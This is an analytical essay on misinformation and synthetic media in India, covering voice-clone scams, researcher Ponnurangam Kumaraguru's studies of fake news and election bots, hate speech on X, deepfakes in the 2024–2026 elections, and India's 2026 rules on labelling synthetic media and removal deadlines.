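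The main difficulty is getting people to check. Nobody in Kumaraguru's early studies phoned customer service, but in the campus trial many people phoned or emailed the university's help desk about the fake emails, possibly because it was local and easy to reach. If so, calling a relative should come more naturally than calling a bank, though a scammer who begs for secrecy or says his phone is broken can make that harder.

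A family code word helps when the nephew doesn't answer his phone. The family agrees on a word in advance, never posts it online, and asks for it whenever a caller wants money. A fraudster who doesn't know the word can't give it, however good the cloned voice is. But a frightened relative may forget it in a real emergency, and an aunt may accept the excuse that her nephew is too upset to remember. Calling back first therefore makes sense, as does ringing someone else in the family before sending money if the caller can't give the word.

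## Election misinformation and the duties of platforms

People can expose a caller posing as a relative by calling the relative back, but voters can't call the prime minister to check whether a clip of him giving a speech is real. They depend on fact-checkers, on the platforms that carry the clip, and on what the law requires of those platforms. Kumaraguru has spoken about elections and WhatsApp, though mostly in 2018 and 2019.

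Kumaraguru made his clearest remark on regulation in September 2018, soon after the WhatsApp lynchings. Thiagarajan (2018) quotes him in *WhatsApp has evolved into a fake news medium and needs IT solutions*: "Instead of rigid restrictions, we need to build interventions to create better awareness". India's Supreme Court had recently warned that blanket government monitoring of messages would create a "surveillance state", so "rigid restrictions" may refer to state monitoring, legal duties on WhatsApp, or both.

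Before the 2019 general election, Kumaraguru told his institute's blog how fake Twitter followers were sold. A buyer could pay for about 1,000 accounts that would remain followers for three years, according to IIIT Hyderabad's *2019 Elections* (2019). He wanted to build a tool that would show a politician's follower count next to a count that excluded bots (accounts run mainly by software). He also thought doctored content could sway voters even after it was debunked. But he acknowledged about his own data, "I don't know the impact of such data on the man on the ground".

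### Languages, encryption and new users

In November 2022, Kumaraguru and three co-authors published a two-page article in the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery on why fake news is hard to fight in India. They cite a 214% rise in fake-news cases in the first pandemic year. They also describe FactDrill, their collection of 22,435 stories checked by Indian fact-checkers between 2013 and 2020. Politics was the main subject. The number of false stories grew over the period, and regional languages entered the data in 2018. Some of that growth probably reflects more fact-checking, since the collection includes only stories that were checked. Alt News, a prominent Indian fact-checker, for example, started only in February 2017.

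In the article, Kumaraguru and his co-authors argue that India needs its own solutions. The country has 22 official languages and only about 11% of its people speak English, yet detection works best in English. The number of internet users grew from 137 million in 2012 to more than 600 million in 2019, faster than many newcomers could adjust, a problem Kumaraguru had also raised with Heikkilä. WhatsApp has more than 530 million users in India, according to the broadcaster DW. Because it encrypts their messages, Kumaraguru and his co-authors conclude that false stories there can be stopped only with the users' support.

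Kumaraguru and his colleagues' main remedy for misinformation is to bring existing fact-checks to the people who need them. SachBoloPls ("speak the truth please") is a Twitter bot that users can call into a conversation. It compares the original tweet with a database of fact-checks and posts the result as a reply. They thought a similar system could work on WhatsApp and in regional languages.

This could help with recycled rumours. Kiran Garimella, a researcher who studies WhatsApp, said in BusinessWorld's *‘Cheapfakes’, not deepfakes, spread election lies in India* that fact-checkers had already dealt with 40% of the viral content people were forwarding. But a database can't match a fake that nobody has checked, and SachBoloPls and WhatsFarzi work only if a user asks. The article also calls for "policy decisions" designed for India without saying what they should require of platforms.

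### The 2019 bots

Kumaraguru's group studied the 2019 election mainly through Twitter. *Hashtags are (not) judgemental* (2019), which he co-wrote, compared candidates' popularity in hashtags with whether they won. A second study, *Are Bots Humans?* (Hitkul, Gurjar and colleagues, 2020), looked for manipulation. The team collected 45.6 million tweets from 2.2 million accounts between February and June 2019, using a list of 3,698 election hashtags that they updated hourly.

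They ran about a million of the accounts through Botometer, a program that scores how automated an account appears. To reduce errors, they kept only the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring tenths, which left 104,626 apparent bots and the same number of apparent humans. The typical bot account was 178 days old on the first day of voting, compared with 2,516 days for the humans.

Automated accounts normally post through Twitter's programming interface, but three quarters of the bots' traffic came from Android phones. Their activity rose early, peaked at around 6:00 and fell sharply after 15:00. Hitkul and colleagues interpreted this pattern as a working day and concluded that people ran many of the accounts, probably in the parties' "IT cells", which are teams that promote a party online. The accounts drew little response, as only 1.3% of all interactions went from humans to bots.

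Some of this has a simpler explanation. Botometer was trained mostly on Western accounts, and the paper acknowledges that Indian screen names could make it less accurate. If it labelled ordinary new users as bots, those "bots" would naturally tweet from cheap phones. The working day is also uncertain, because Twitter supplies times in UTC and the paper doesn't mention converting them. If they weren't converted, activity peaked at 11:30 Indian time and dropped after 20:30, which looks less like an office shift.

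Other evidence does show organised posting by people. Jakesch (2021), in *Trend Alert*, traced hundreds of nationwide Twitter trends in the same election to WhatsApp groups where organisers gave volunteers messages to post. DFRLab's *#ElectionWatch* also found automated posting. Fifty accounts had produced 61% of the traffic it examined for a hashtag welcoming Prime Minister Narendra Modi to Tamil Nadu, and bots had also pushed a hashtag against him. A platform that removed only automated accounts would miss the volunteers, who were real people expressing a political view, even if someone else had written their messages.

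### Looser moderation at X

The group's most direct evidence on what platforms do comes from outside India. In *X-posing Free Speech* (2024), Arun, Chhatani, Kumaraguru and colleagues studied Twitter, now X, for a month before and a month after Elon Musk took it over in October 2022. They collected every English tweet, excluding retweets, that contained one of 32 slurs, about a million in all. From these, they identified 6,168 users who had posted at least three hateful tweets, then collected everything those users had posted in the period.

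After the takeover, the share of hateful content in these users' own tweets rose by about 33%. The increase was about 50% for both racist and religious hate. Retweets of their hateful posts also spread faster, with new links between users rising from 1,793 to 4,814 a day.

The paper also reports a 33% rise in tweets containing the slurs, but its daily averages rose only about 9%, from 15,337 to 16,658. These averages account for almost exactly the full million tweets. The 33% figure may be an average across the 32 slurs, in which a rare word counts as much as a common one.

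Arun and colleagues acknowledge they can't show that looser moderation caused the change. The American midterm elections fell in the second month, and some users may have become bolder because they expected Musk to tolerate more, regardless of what the moderators did.

They propose relaxing the rules later for the few users who contribute most to the spread of hate. A platform would have to identify those users beforehand, and the paper's best attempt, using profiles and earlier tweets, explained only about a quarter of the variation in influence. Their other suggestions are more practical: Community Notes (corrections that users write and rate), replies that counter hateful claims, and AI moderation with human review. The study concerns hate speech in English, so it supports the general case for moderation better than any particular rule on deepfakes.

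### What fact-checkers found in 2024

Deepfakes did not flood India's 2024 general election, though many people had expected them to disrupt it. The Forum on Information and Democracy (2024) attributes this mainly to the limits of the tools available in India and the cost of making a sophisticated fake. It also reports that more than 300 journalists from at least 50 newsrooms joined the Shakti Collective, a fact-checking project. A review of 1,536 news articles from January to June 2024 by Dhanuraj, Harilal and Solomon found 62 separate cases involving AI, including legitimate campaigning as well as deception.

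The Deepfakes Analysis Unit had a closer view through its WhatsApp tipline. Its head describes the process in *Year of elections* (Raina, 2024). Staff review each audio or video file and, if they suspect AI, run it through several detectors. When at least three indicate manipulation, the unit asks outside forensic experts for an analysis, then publishes a report and sends it to the person who submitted the clip. Like Factly's checks, this takes time, and the three-detector rule could miss a fake that most of the tools fail to recognise.

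During the campaign the unit saw fewer deepfakes than videos with synthetic audio. It also saw many cheapfakes, some of which combined an AI voice with pictures made without generative AI. By the definition used here, a cloned voice that makes a politician appear to say something they never said is a deepfake even if the pictures are genuine. The finding is therefore better understood as a shortage of convincing fake *video* than of AI deception in general.

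Raina told the news site Context (2024) that most of the content people flagged had been altered by simple methods rather than deepfaked. Pratik Sinha of Alt News complained in the same article that social media companies had put money into debunking deepfakes when they should have studied the market better. Tipline submissions can't show how common deepfakes were, because people send in only what they already doubt.

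Voice clones were popular because they cost almost nothing. BOOM's *Deepfakes underwhelm as political parties rely on cheap AI voice clones* (2024) found that a post on X with a fake recording of a politician and a YouTuber had more than 91,600 views, and that posts sharing the audio had no visible Community Note. A Facebook page also spent about 4,500 to 5,000 rupees promoting each of two fake videos that predicted a candidate would win by a huge margin. Facebook could have checked those videos without reading anyone's private messages, since the page was paying it to show them to more people.

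### The state elections

The most serious case in the state elections that followed occurred in Maharashtra in November 2024. Late on the night before voting, the official account of the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which governs nationally, posted what it called leaked conversations that implicated a rival politician in a scam. Analyses by the fact-checkers BOOM and Logically Facts indicated that at least three of the clips were AI-generated. In *Synthetic Media in Elections and Politics in India*, Waghre (2026) reported that the posts were still online in January 2026 and found no public evidence that the Election Commission had acted.

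In 2025 the BJP's state units, particularly in Assam and Delhi, repeatedly posted material demonising Muslims. Some of it was synthetic, and they seldom labelled it. The BJP's opponents used AI against Modi, for example in a video where his late mother appears to criticise him. In Bihar, which voted in late 2025, parties used AI to personalise messages and to recreate dead politicians as campaigners. Waghre says it is unclear how persuasive such uses are.

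Four states and one union territory were due to vote in early 2026. Waghre expected more synthetic media in those elections, reasoning that technical limits, not restraint, had held parties back in 2024. Events in Maharashtra, Assam and Delhi are consistent with that explanation, but they don't show how common AI fakes were in the 2026 campaigns.

### Labels and deadlines

In India, the Election Commission's advisories apply to political parties. The IT ministry's rules for intermediaries, the legal term for services that carry users' content, apply to platforms and to many services that generate synthetic media.

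| Date | Who must act | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Parties | Remove unlawful synthetic content within three hours of notice |
| January 2025 | Parties | Label synthetic campaign material |
| October 2025 | Parties | Cover at least 10% of the visible area with the label, name the creator and keep records |
| February 2026 | Intermediaries | Label realistic synthetic media and obey official removal orders within three hours |

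The ministry's October 2025 draft also had a 10% rule for label size. After objections from industry and others, the final amendment to the IT Rules, in force since 20 February 2026, requires a prominent label but doesn't fix its size. The amendment covers computer-generated or computer-altered audio, images and video that look authentic and could pass for a real person or event, but not routine editing such as colour correction.

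Services that let people make synthetic material must label it and, where technically feasible, embed data that identifies its origin. Large social media platforms must ask users whether an upload is synthetic, check the answer with technical tools, and label synthetic uploads. Checking is the hardest part because detectors and watermarks have weaknesses.

The amendment also gave platforms three hours, down from 36, to remove unlawful content after a court order or government notice. This limit applies whether or not the content was made with AI. For complaints about intimate images, the limit fell from 24 hours to two. A platform that fails to comply risks losing its protection from liability for what its users post.

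### Who decides what comes down

The best argument for firmer duties is that platforms can do things that voters and fact-checkers can't. They can refuse to promote a fake for money, put a correction beside every copy and suspend accounts that keep posting fakes. Companies that make the tools can also help. ElevenLabs, a voice-generation company, banned a series of users after the Deepfakes Analysis Unit reported misuse to it. Speed matters because a false clip released the night before a vote can do damage before fact-checkers publish anything.

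But a short deadline starts only when somebody sends an order. In Maharashtra, the parties were already under a three-hour rule, and the clips stayed up because no authority visibly enforced it. A shorter deadline for X would have made no difference without an order to X.

Fast removal also gives more power to whoever issues the orders, and officials have treated similar jokes differently. In May 2024, police in Kolkata threatened people who had shared a synthetic video of Mamata Banerjee, then West Bengal's chief minister, dancing. When a similar video of Modi appeared, he called it a "delight". A realistic parody can fall under the new labelling rules, and a platform with three hours to comply has little time to dispute an order against one. According to Waghre, the head of the BJP's IT cell also tried to dismiss real videos as synthetic. A hurried platform might believe such a claim and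 remove genuine footage.

For political content, labels and limits on paid promotion are therefore easier to justify than removal within three hours. The short deadline makes more sense for intimate images, where the harm is immediate and there is rarely any public debate to protect.

Kumaraguru's record is closest to this middle position. In 2018 he preferred awareness to "rigid restrictions", and the 2024 paper favours active moderation that leaves room for open debate, with humans reviewing what AI flags. Neither his 2018 comments nor the paper addresses compulsory labels or removal deadlines, and Precog's news list up to August 2026 has no item on them. He doesn't appear to have said publicly whether a ministry, a court or the platform should decide whether a political video is fake.
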